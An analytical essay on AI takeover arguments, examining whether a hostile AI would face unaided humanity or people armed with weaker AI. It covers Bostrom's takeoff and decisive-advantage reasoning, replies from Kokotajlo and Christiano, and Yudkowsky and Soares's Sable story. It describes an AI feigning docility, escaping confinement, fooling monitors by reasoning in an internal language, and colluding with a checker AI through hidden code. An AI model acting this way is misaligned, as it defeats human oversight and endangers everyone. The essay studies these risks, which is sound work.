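# Unaided humanity or humanity armed with weaker AI as the opponent in AI takeover arguments

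## What "the opponent" means in arguments about AI takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity against its will, by force, deception or both. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for more than a decade about whether it could happen and how likely it is. Most of the debate is about how capable the AI might become and whether it would seek power, but its chance of success also depends on who opposes it. Some writers assume the opponent is people with roughly today's tools (the unaided baseline). Others assume it is people who already use AI systems somewhat weaker than the attacker for defence, research and advice (the aided baseline). Many do not state which they mean.

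Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "takeover" only for cases in which AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. He sets aside the worries that a group of people might use AI to dominate everyone else and that a world full of AI might grow too complex for humans to understand or steer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar distinction within "loss of control", which covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. Only the active kind has an opponent in the full sense, because people who gradually cede control do not resist.

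An argument that an AI takeover could succeed needs an AI with some level of ability, a motive and an opponent. The motive usually comes from misalignment, meaning that the AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Whether AI systems will be misaligned is a large, separate dispute, and everything below takes the motive as given. Holden Karnofsky also sets motive aside in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, and asks only how a fight would go.

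It is easy to overlook the opponent in arguments about AI takeover. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an active loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the AI access and opportunity. These capabilities include the ability to evade other actors' attempts to regain control. How capable the AI must be depends on who is trying to regain control and what equipment they have. Experts do not agree on the level required, according to the report, and part of their disagreement may well be about the opponent.

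### Four possible opponents

Most definitions of very capable AI compare it with a single person. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, defines superhuman systems as somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the debate, set the bar higher, at an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) repeats his definition. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The last two definitions leave open whether "humans" means each human or all of them working together, and the difference is large. An AI that meets Grace's definition could out-plan the best general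 alive but might not out-plan a general staff with thousands of officers, satellites and a budget.

If the opponent is today's institutions, then "smarter than humans" has to mean more than smarter than any one person. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* includes the claim that the number and diversity of people could overcome an AI much smarter than any individual. The economist Glen Weyl goes further in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), arguing that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are already superintelligent because they do things no person can do alone.

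Several writers reply that institutions are strong in some ways and weak in others. An Arbital article, *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, points out that a company has no basic speed advantage over its employees, since adding people does not make anyone think faster, and that it can do little to improve their minds. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) adds that people can exchange thoughts only as fast as they can speak or write, and that societies struggle to coordinate. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems far more powerful than present human groups. These replies do not refute the point about numbers, but they show where an AI would need its advantage. An AI that is only slightly cleverer than the best person, but runs as many fast copies that share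 what they know, might beat an institution that a single brilliant mind could not.

The forum essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), by the writer Roko, is unusually explicit that the opponent an AI would have to beat is today's institutions. Roko was answering sceptics who saw no plausible way for an AI to end the human race. He replies that a good enough strategist could do it with improved drones, cyberweapons, bioweapons and robots, without any exotic technology. The AI would have to overcome the "human-aligned superorganisms" that exist now, such as governments, NGOs and militaries, and once they have fallen, he writes, individuals will offer almost no resistance. He supports this with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and the decline of chimpanzees at human hands. In both comparisons the losing side lacks the winner's technology, as the unaided baseline assumes of humanity.

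Other AI systems do appear in Roko's story, though. An AI adviser quietly gains control of the company that built it, hacks into rival developers and installs copies of itself in their best systems. Alternatively, the rival systems develop anti-human goals on their own, or one bribes the rest. Either way, every AI that might have helped people is on the attacker's side before the fighting starts. A commenter under the essay disputed this step, writing that if no single AI is in charge, "my good AI will stop your bad AI". The commenter conceded that the AI might be too persuasive for anyone to control, or that all AI systems might cooperate against humanity, but denied that either follows from the mere existence of an AI smarter than people.

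That comment describes institutions that have AI of their own. If their AI is one step behind the attacker's, "smarter than humans" has to mean smarter than humans and their AI together, a standard that becomes harder to meet whenever their AI improves. Bales briefly makes this point, arguing that if an AI used force, people would retaliate with whatever AI systems they controlled, and even less sophisticated ones "might help to close the capability gap". In a world with several advanced systems, people might also ally with some against others. Bales infers that an AI might judge force too risky and prefer to trade with people.

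If the defenders' AI is as capable as the attacker's, the attacker gains no advantage from being smarter than humans. It then needs some other advantage, such as surprise or a willingness to break rules. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, focus on rule-breaking. A defensive AI answers to people and companies bound by law, while a hostile one can seize servers, steal money and manipulate people. They add that the lawful side has legitimate funds, manpower, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. The opposite extreme from equality is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

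### What an aided baseline has to specify

"People with weaker AI" is still too vague an opponent to support a conclusion. A writer who uses it has to settle four matters.

The capability gap is how far the attacking AI is ahead of the best AI available to the defenders. A single figure for this gap can mislead, because an attacker might be far ahead at hacking but barely ahead at persuasion, and would then plan its attack around hacking. Bales places the danger of domination in a middle range of capability, where AI is strong enough to win but people can still threaten it or do useful work for it. Above that range, it no longer has a reason to dominate them. Weaker AI helpers would plausibly raise both ends of the range, because the attacker would need more ability to win and people would remain a threat at higher levels of AI capability.

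It also matters whether the helpers are trusted, meaning that their users have good reason to believe they will not side with the attacker. The defenders' AI will probably come from the same kind of training as the attacker, perhaps from the same company, and training can go wrong without anyone noticing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. During training, nobody could have told the intended goal from the one the agent had learned. A helper with a flaw like this might serve its users well until an attack changed its circumstances. The worst case is collusion, where systems that should check one another cooperate against the people who rely on them. Karnofsky's argument depends on collusion. The report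 also describes research aimed at building AI that makes predictions without being an agent, which could monitor agents that nobody fully trusts.

AI helpers may exist when the attack comes but not be widely used. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, separate a small group of well-defended organisations from the many that lag behind. Google is in the first group. It used AI to find a bug in SQLite, a common database engine, and fixed it before release. For the rest, they cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. These are old, cheap measures, so it would be optimistic to assume that AI defences will spread quickly by themselves. The helpers may also arrive late. *Preparing for the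 Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of AI that can disrupt a society's collective reasoning, which may well come before AI that can competently govern it.

The offence-defence balance is how much effort it takes to stop an attack compared with the effort of making it. The phrase comes from military studies, but some writers use it to mean the extent of the damage, and others the temptation to attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) includes a warning that a single definition is probably not feasible. Murphy and Stone report a result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that the balance in computer security shifts with the scale of effort. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not yet fixed, so when both sides put in little effort, extra effort on both sides tends to help the attacker. But a fixed system has a finite number of flaws, so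 when both put in a lot, the defender can find nearly all of them, and further effort helps the defence.

In biology, however, defenders could have the better AI and still lose. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that a very capable protein model might not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model had helped to design.

### An example with invented numbers

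Suppose a takeover needs five steps. The AI must escape its developers' monitoring, copy itself to outside computers, gather money, gain control of weapons or infrastructure, and defeat the response. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so success at one doesn't change the odds of the others. The probabilities here are invented to show how the reasoning works and are not estimates.

If each of a takeover plan's five steps has a 0.95 probability of success against unaided people, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. If each step has a 0.5 probability of success against people aided by weaker AI, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A reader who assumes unaided opponents therefore concludes that takeover is likely, while one who assumes aided opponents concludes that it is remote, even though the attacker's abilities and plan are the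 same.

The aided figure assumes loyal helpers. Let q be the chance that they side with the attacker, and suppose that their defection puts people back at the unaided odds. The total is then

P = q × 0.95⁵ + (1 − q) × 0.5⁵

which comes to about 0.11 for q = 0.1 and 0.40 for q = 0.5. The right-hand column of the table shows the opposite extreme from independence, in which the five steps always succeed or fail together.

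| Whom the AI faces | Independent steps | Steps that succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Aided people, q = 0 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Aided people, q = 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Aided people, q = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With independent steps and q = 0.1, nearly three quarters of the risk comes from the one case in ten where the helpers defect. Better defences therefore help little. If they cut the attacker's chance of success at each step from 0.5 to 0.3, the total risk falls only from 0.11 to 0.08, while halving q brings it down to 0.07. Two people who agree on everything else about the aided baseline can still reach very different estimates of the risk because they disagree about q, and the dispute tends to turn to q once both sides accept that people will have AI.

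The low figure depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent, and real steps would probably not be. The same skill at hacking would help an AI to escape monitoring, copy itself and steal money. Suppose the attacker's lead is equally likely to be wide or narrow, and each step succeeds with probability 0.9 if it is wide and 0.1 if it is narrow. Each step still has an average chance of 0.5, but the whole plan now succeeds with probability of about 0.30, roughly ten times the figure for independent steps. Dependence can also favour the defenders. If every success leaves traces that put people on guard, so that the chance of success falls from 0.5 for the first step to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the later ones, the plan succeeds about once in 800 attempts.

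The number of attempts matters too. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models computer intrusion. In its model, the chance of at least one breach depends on the number of defences, the number of attacks, and how fast defenders detect an intruder compared with the time the intruder needs to get past each defence. A small loss of relative speed for defenders has the same effect as an exponential rise in the number of attacks. Defenders can regain some relative speed by slowing everything down, for instance by requiring human approval for risky actions. Without such measures, an attacker who could make twenty independent attempts, each with a 0.03 chance of success and no penalty for failure, would have a chance of about 0.46 of succeeding at least once.

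The example also assumes that the attacker must complete every step. Barten and Martin consider an attacker with several routes to power, any one of which would be enough, and conclude that a defence fails altogether if it fails in even one such domain. If the five items were alternative routes, each with a 0.5 chance of success, the attacker would succeed with probability 0.97.

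## Bostrom's argument from one project far ahead of the rest

The best-known argument for AI takeover relies on a lead so large that the defenders' tools hardly matter. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, asks whether one project could get far enough ahead of all the others to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it dominate the world. A project here is any company, government or group that builds advanced AI. It could then form what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

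A project that could take over might not try. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have been in a position to achieve a decisive military advantage, yet it did not try to rule the world. He expects an AI to be less restrained. Few people would gamble everything they own, but an AI's goals might favour such a gamble. Human conspirators have to worry that one of them will betray the rest, but a single AI does not. With a wide enough lead, conquest would also require little sacrifice. Whether an AI that tried could succeed depends on how far behind everyone else is, which Bostrom thinks depends mainly on how fast the takeoff is.

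### How speed decides who the opponent is

Bostrom uses "takeoff" for the transition from human-level to vastly superhuman AI, and he times it against two baselines. The human baseline is what a representative adult in a developed country can do with available information sources and technological aids. The civilisation baseline is the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. He fixes both at their levels in 2014, when he was writing, and keeps the human baseline there even if people later become more capable. "Strong superintelligence" lies far above both. Fixed baselines are sensible for timing a takeoff, but anyone who reads them as a description of the AI's opponent has adopted the unaided baseline, because these baselines don't rise when people acquire AI helpers along the way.

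A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, so people can rely only on preparations they have already made. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, which leaves time to test new defences and replace them with better ones. In a moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, Bostrom thinks people could apply existing systems to the new problem but would not have time to develop or deploy new ones, such as new network security protocols. His view seems too pessimistic about software, because if defenders have AI near human level, it can write and test security tools for them. His view is more convincing for treaties and political institutions, which would still be limited by how fast people act.

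The speed of a takeoff also affects how many projects go through it at the same time. To estimate the usual gap between rivals, Bostrom looks at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union competed over. The second country was about 49 months behind with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb and 60 with missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads, but only four with satellites and intercontinental missiles, and one with human spaceflight. He concludes that two projects would almost certainly not go through a fast takeoff at the same time, that several probably would in a slow one, and that a moderate one could go either way.

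If an AI's ability doubles every D months, a project L months ahead has 2^(L/D) times its rival's ability. In the table, the lead stays at six months and only the doubling time changes.

| Ability doubles every | Leader's ability compared with the rival's | Rival's level when the leader reaches 64 times human level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.04 times | 62 times human level |
| 1 year | 1.41 times | 45 times human level |
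| 3 months | 4 times | 16 times human level |
| 1 month | 64 times | human level |

Ability has no agreed unit, so these numbers only illustrate how the gap depends on the speed of doubling. With yearly doubling, the attacker faces people whose AI is nearly as capable as it is. With monthly doubling, the defenders' best AI has only just reached human level, and most of the world lacks even that. If the defenders need another six months to put the rival's AI to use, the gap widens to a factor of 2 with yearly doubling and 4,096 with monthly doubling.

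Bostrom also expects the doubling time to shrink during the takeoff. He treats the rate of improvement as the design effort going into a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. People supply most of the effort at first, but after a point he calls the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, so each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next. In one example, outside effort alone doubles the AI's ability every 18 months, and the difficulty falls as ability rises. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and ability has grown a thousandfold just under 18 months after the crossover. If a rival follows the same curve six months behind, the leader is 1.26 times as able as the rival when it reaches the crossover and about 260 times as able when its ability has grown a thousandfold. Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration, and it can't hold all the way to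 the 18-month mark, when ability becomes infinite.

His main example of a moderate takeoff follows the same pattern. An AI takes nine months to get from the human baseline to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leading project is six months ahead. When it finishes, its rival is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom concludes that the leader has a decisive strategic advantage and could disable its competitors. The rival has had AI above the human baseline for six months, so the opponent in this example has AI help, but from a much weaker system than the leader's. Besides the head start, the conclusion requires that most of the progress come in a late burst and that the leader turn its intellectual advantage into physical power before the rival catches up six months later. The second condition is more doubtful, because factories and weapons take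 time to build even for someone who knows exactly what to build.

Bostrom grants that followers usually narrow a lead by copying the leader, but he thinks an AI would keep secrets better than a company does because it has no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach. He notes in an endnote, however, that an AI is software, so a thief could carry it off on a portable memory device.

### What the superpowers are measured against

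Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that a superintelligent AI could use: intelligence amplification (improving AI systems, including itself), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. At first he says only that an AI has a superpower if it "sufficiently excels" at the task, but a few pages later he explains the comparison. For strategizing, manipulation and hacking, the AI must excel relative to other agents, such as strategic rivals, the people it tries to influence and computer security experts. For the other three, its ability must "substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization". He concludes that at most one agent can hold a given superpower at any time.

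The superpowers, unlike the two baselines, are measured against the world as it is at the time, including whatever AI other people have. An AI could be far more capable than all of humanity as it was in 2014 and still have no superpower, because its rivals were equally capable. Bostrom's statement that a full-blown superintelligence would have all six superpowers is therefore true only if there is just one superintelligence. Saying that an AI has the hacking superpower already assumes that it far outperforms the defenders' AI at hacking, so the term can't be used to prove that it does. Bostrom recognizes this and gives it as the main reason why the speed of the takeoff matters. Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, denies that the danger depends on superpowers.

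### The takeover, phase by phase

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI "has as yet no peers". The scenario has four phases, and the defenders' equipment changes little between them.

In the pre-criticality phase, scientists build a "seed AI" that can improve itself but still needs programmers to do most of the work. The rest of the world has ordinary research tools. Bostrom doesn't describe any rival projects, although they would most plausibly have a similar system in this phase, since much of the progress still comes from human research that many groups can read.

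In the recursive self-improvement phase, the AI becomes better than its programmers at designing AI. Its ability grows rapidly until it is strongly superintelligent and has all six superpowers, while everyone else's tools stay the same. Assuming that their tools don't change is reasonable if the phase lasts a few days. If it lasts two years, other people's AI improves too, and the AI might end the phase with no superpowers, since these depend on how capable the competition is.

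During covert preparation the AI works out a plan, hides its abilities and pretends to be docile. If its developers have confined it to an isolated computer, it persuades someone to connect it or hacks its way out. It then collects money, computing power and human accomplices. The programmers and gatekeepers it has to fool have no AI of their own to watch its behaviour, check what it tells them or look for strange payments. Weaker AI would probably help most in this phase, because the attacker still needs secrecy and a monitor can notice an unexplained transfer of money without being as clever as whoever made it. Bostrom admits that better cybersecurity might slow the AI down, but doubts that this would change the result, because one pliable accomplice would probably be enough for the AI to start building its own equipment.

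The overt implementation phase begins when the AI no longer needs to hide. The AI might start by killing everyone and destroying "any automatic systems humans have created that could offer intelligent opposition". This is the only place in the scenario where the defenders have AI, and it appears only as a target. Bostrom's example is a weapon the AI has already spread around the world in amounts too small to detect, which assumes that nobody has AI capable of finding it. He also mentions slower routes, such as manipulating politics and financial markets or hacking existing weapons. These routes would give the defenders' systems more chances to interfere, but Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would not need to use them.

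### No opponents, or many

Bostrom also describes a threshold for a system that faces no intelligent opposition or competition. A system that is patient and careful about existential risks passes this "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" if it could eventually colonise and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe. Bostrom thinks the threshold is very low. Present-day humanity passes it, and people with stone axes and fire may have passed it 20,000 years ago.

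The threshold measures what an agent could do once nobody is left to resist it, so it doesn't show that an AI needs very little ability to take over the world. If it measured the ability to overcome resistance, any modern state would already have enough to conquer all the others. Bostrom makes this distinction, noting that an agent's power also depends on its abilities relative to those of agents with conflicting goals.

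The other is his chapter on worlds in which several superintelligent agencies compete and none has a decisive strategic advantage. Each AI's opponents are then AIs of similar ability, and the main danger to people is economic. Bostrom compares people to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s, after tractors and cars took over their work. Unlike horses, people own capital, so if machines did all the work and nearly all income went to the owners of capital, people could become enormously rich without earning wages. Their share of the economy would still tend to shrink, since a machine that is both investor and skilled worker can probably earn a higher return than a person who has only money.

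Bostrom makes an exception for people who have fully solved the problem of controlling AI. They could have a machine manage their savings without a conflict of interest, and would earn the same return as the machines do. Such a machine corresponds to the trusted AI in the aided baseline, though it manages money instead of helping to fight a war. People without one depend on the machines respecting property rights, which Bostrom does not take for granted. He also doubts that a world of many competing AIs would last.

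### If the others have AI too

The main reply to Bostrom builds on his own view that several projects would advance together in a slow takeoff. Katja Grace (2014) applied this point to his main example in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book. She noted that most of the leader's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader. If so, others would also advance during the nine months the leader takes to get from the human baseline to the crossover.

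The group also discussed how much a project with a billion-dollar budget would have to improve to overpower everyone else. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would give it only a modest fraction of world output, and a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that it would not have to outproduce the world, since it could steal. Christiano answered that it would then have to be better at theft than everyone else, and that a rich company was more likely to have its own assets seized. He thought an AI might do well in all-out conflict against the world of 2014 because that world was "completely unprepared", but he would be surprised if this were still true once human-level AI looked plausible. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change would give the leader a decisive advantage,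 especially if it came as a surprise, but they disagreed about how likely such a change is.

Most of the argument is therefore about moderate speeds. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes an older forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. That is moderate on Bostrom's scale, and he thinks a moderate takeoff could have either one contender or several.

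Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argued in a 2019 post, "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage", that a modest lead might be enough even in a soft takeoff, by which he meant something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology would have been enough to take over the world. Part of his evidence was that a single warship could sometimes defeat a whole fleet of an older type. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the lead required falls to between 3 years and 0.3 years. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today, so he thought there was a reasonable chance that an AI project would have one and keep it for long enough. In this argument, the project's opponents lose even though they have AI, possibly good AI.

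Kokotajlo later decided that the argument was wrong. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose AI researchers everywhere find 100 ideas a year, and the leading project has 300 that nobody else knows, which puts it three years ahead. If the pace rises to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. By Kokotajlo's rule, the lead needed for a takeover has meanwhile fallen from 30 years to 3, so the project still has a tenth of what it needs. To stay three years ahead, it would need ten times as many secret ideas.

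The correction also applies to the table above. If most progress is public, leads get shorter as progress speeds up. If the lead shrinks from six months to half a month while the doubling time falls from a year to a month, the gap stays at 1.41. The gap reaches 64-fold only if the leader can keep its six-month lead, as it could if every project kept all its discoveries secret. The leader would therefore face a nearly unaided opponent only if progress were both fast and secret, so Bostrom's remarks about loyal AI systems and stolen software matter more to his conclusion than their brevity suggests.

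Kokotajlo still believes a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a soft takeoff and that such leads are common. He also thinks a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage, though he does not derive the figure. Christiano agreed a major country could pull ahead and win a war, but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo answers that the company would not have to fight. He imagines it, probably already under the control of its own AI, taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". The attacker would then gain the government's AI systems along with everything else the government controls.

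## Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect no help from weaker AI

Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed about whether one company could get far enough ahead of rivals that also have AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect people to lose either way. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and Soares is its president. They reject the aided baseline, arguing that an AI weak enough to be safe can do too little and that nobody knows how to make a stronger one that people could trust. Most of the argument is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities or better, will kill everyone. He and Soares returned to it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in an online supplement that answers readers' questions.

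### Too weak to matter or too strong to trust

Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. A cautious developer therefore doesn't make anyone safer just by building a harmless AI, because a less cautious one will soon build a dangerous AI. He writes that a sponge is harmless too, but building one does not stop a rival company from destroying the world six months later.

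Yudkowsky argues that somebody has to use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act", which stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He does not recommend this and chose it as a mild overestimate of the power required. A "pivotal weak act" would be one that an AI could perform while it was still too weak to be a threat, and he argues that there are none. In his view, people cannot perform a pivotal act with their own abilities, because the rivals they would have to stop are about as capable as they are. The AI would therefore have to work out something that its developers could not, and weakness alone would no longer make such an AI safe.

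Yudkowsky argues that people cannot make a powerful AI safe by checking its plans, because an AI whose plans they could fully follow before carrying them out would have to be much weaker than they are in that field. He also argues that catching a hostile AI would not be enough. Researchers who looked inside a medium-strength system and saw it planning to kill them would still not know how to build a stronger one that had no such plan. He accepts that developers can learn from weak systems whose failures are survivable, but he expects many of the worst problems to appear only in more capable systems.

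The argument against weak pivotal acts is strongest for problems that need a new idea, but many defensive jobs need hours of work rather than new ideas. A million copies of an AI no cleverer than a good security engineer might not invent anything that engineers could not, but they could examine far more software than the world's engineers have time to read. This work would not be pivotal in Yudkowsky's sense, because the attacker would still be there afterwards. His argument rules out only a single weak act that ends the danger, so a long series of weak acts might still keep the danger down, unless defence is hopeless for some other reason.

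Yudkowsky and Soares now propose a remedy that also needs no powerful AI. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page of the supplement, they call for an international ban on frontier AI, backed by monitoring and, if necessary, military force. Inspectors would have to find hidden data centres, and weaker AI could plausibly help them do so, even if it would be useless in a fight with a superintelligence.

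### How much weak AI could harden the world

Yudkowsky and Soares also think defence is hopeless because of the weaknesses a superintelligence could exploit. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's standard example is an AI that emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, persuades or bribes someone to mix the proteins the laboratories send back, and so obtains microscopic machines that kill everyone at the same moment. People in this example have no AI of their own. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider what people could do with some warning, such as making screening of DNA orders compulsory. They ask whether a laboratory in another country might fill a suspicious order for a high enough price, and how hard it would be for a clever AI to fool the screening.

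Yudkowsky and Soares think "dumb AIs" could find and fix many superficial flaws in computer security, but that an AI able to secure the whole internet against a superintelligence "would almost surely be dangerous in its own right". They point out that foreign spies can listen to American officials' calls through known weaknesses in the telephone network, which regulators are struggling to close. They also argue that a superintelligence shut out of the internet and the laboratories could start a religion, buy robots and build a secret laboratory, or use some channel that nobody has thought of.

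But whether an AI is "dangerous in its own right" depends on whom it would be fighting. An AI that could overpower the world of 2025 might be no threat to a world whose software weaker systems had already repaired. Suppose, in invented units, that an AI of level 100 could take over a world with no AI defences, and that using AI helpers raises the level needed for takeover by k times the helpers' own level. People could safely use helpers just below level 100. If k = 0.2, these would raise the danger level to about 120, which would make helpers just below level 120 safe to use, and those would raise it to about 124. For any k below 1, repeating this process brings the danger level towards a limit of 100/(1 − k), which is 125 in this example.

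| Value of k | Danger level after one round | After two rounds | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 120 | 124 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 175 | 200 |
| 1 | 200 | 300 | none |

Yudkowsky and Soares in effect hold that k is small, because an attacker needs only one gap. If they are right, weaker AI can delay a takeover but not prevent it, even if AI ability grows gradually. If k is 1 or more, each generation of AI can make the world safe for the next. Nobody has measured k, and it probably differs between fields. Garfinkel and Dafoe's point that software has a finite number of flaws suggests that k is fairly high for software. There is less reason for optimism about manipulation, because developers can't repair people's judgement the way they can repair a program.

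Even a high k helps only if AI passes through the intermediate levels, people use each generation of helpers in time, and the helpers work honestly. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt all three conditions.

### The story of Sable

The takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* skips most of the intermediate levels of AI capability. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic runs Sable, an AI it has trained, for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs to work on famous math problems. Sable devotes about 13,000 parallel lines of thought to the math and uses the rest to gain knowledge and improve its ways of thinking. After an hour, it is reasoning in its own internal language, and Galvanic's monitoring systems no longer reliably detect thoughts of escape or resistance.

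These monitors are the closest thing in this part of the story to weaker AI working for people. Sable's thinking has changed since Galvanic built them, so they fail as much because they are out of date as because Sable outwits them. Sable changes so fast because of "parallel scaling", which means it performs better the more machines it runs on. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's comparison of this to 200,000 brains that share memories. AI in Context left parallel scaling out of its video version of the story, partly for simplicity and partly to stay closer to current AI.

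Yudkowsky and Soares are otherwise generous to the defenders. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they explain that they made Galvanic fairly careful to give Sable a challenge, and chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of Sable's expansion. But they give the defenders no AI as smart as Sable. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they say this is their best guess about what will happen. AlphaGo, the first program to beat human champions at Go, had no equal when it appeared, and neither did ChatGPT. They add that very similar systems can have very different effects. A nuclear reaction in which each neutron produces 0.98 new ones dies out, while one with 1.02 explodes. After 1,000 generations, the first has shrunk to less than two billionths of its starting size and the second has grown about 400 million times.

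The neutron comparison is a good reason to take the possibility of a jump seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about how long the leader would be the only system past the threshold. A rival at 0.98 needs only a slight improvement to cross it, so the more similar the systems are, the sooner the others should follow. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that other companies caught up with ChatGPT. For Sable to have no peers, it must win before its rivals catch up, or use that time to stop them.

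Critics who take the danger seriously object that the story skips a period in which many slightly weaker systems exist. During that period, developers could use each system to supervise the next before giving it much power, and a failed takeover attempt might alarm governments in time. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone but calls for the book's other assumptions to be spelled out and defended.

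Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their argument does not require a gap between Sable and other AIs. They say a story about companies improving their AI at the same pace would be harder to write and full of distracting detail about factions. They expect the same ending whether one AI or a collection of them carries out the plan. That follows if the collection acts together, but if some slightly weaker systems still work for people, the omitted factions would decide the result. If no AI jumps ahead, their argument therefore depends more on collusion, or on the claim that defence fails even with honest AI helpers.

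Millidge (2026) disputes the jump itself in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, a reply from January 2026. Millidge considers several competing AIs more likely than a single dominant one, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware can't grow without limit and the gaps between competitors are narrow. Millidge adds that these AIs might compete and cooperate in a fairly stable balance even during very rapid progress. If Millidge is right, Sable is a poor model of the attacker. People might still do badly, since a balance of power among AIs need not include them.

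### Setting strong AIs against each other

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares count any amount of powerful machinery as one AI so long as it does not seriously compete with itself as it grows. Under this definition, the number of systems hardly matters. They argue against relying on rival AIs by arguing that we should expect those rivals to cooperate.

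In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals, sharing the world with humanity, would cooperate with each other and leave people out. Their agreements would rest on each one's ability to reason about the others' code, which people can't do reliably. Suppose people ask one AI to design microscopic machines and another to check the design. The designer secretly wants as many staples as possible, and the checker as many paperclips. Without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify the commitment, it gains by approving a design that kills everyone. In a variant without such commitments, the designer hides in its plans the code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between them, in a form that the checker can recognise but people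 cannot.

Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) objects that an AI's values will probably not take the form of an explicit formula that another AI could read, and that each AI might suspect the other of lying about which code it runs. Eric Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* goes further, arguing that people can readily avoid collusion by using many AI systems with diverse and opposed roles. AI systems can already pass coded messages to each other, as the reviewer in The Argument notes, but exchanging messages is much easier than making a bargain that each side can trust.

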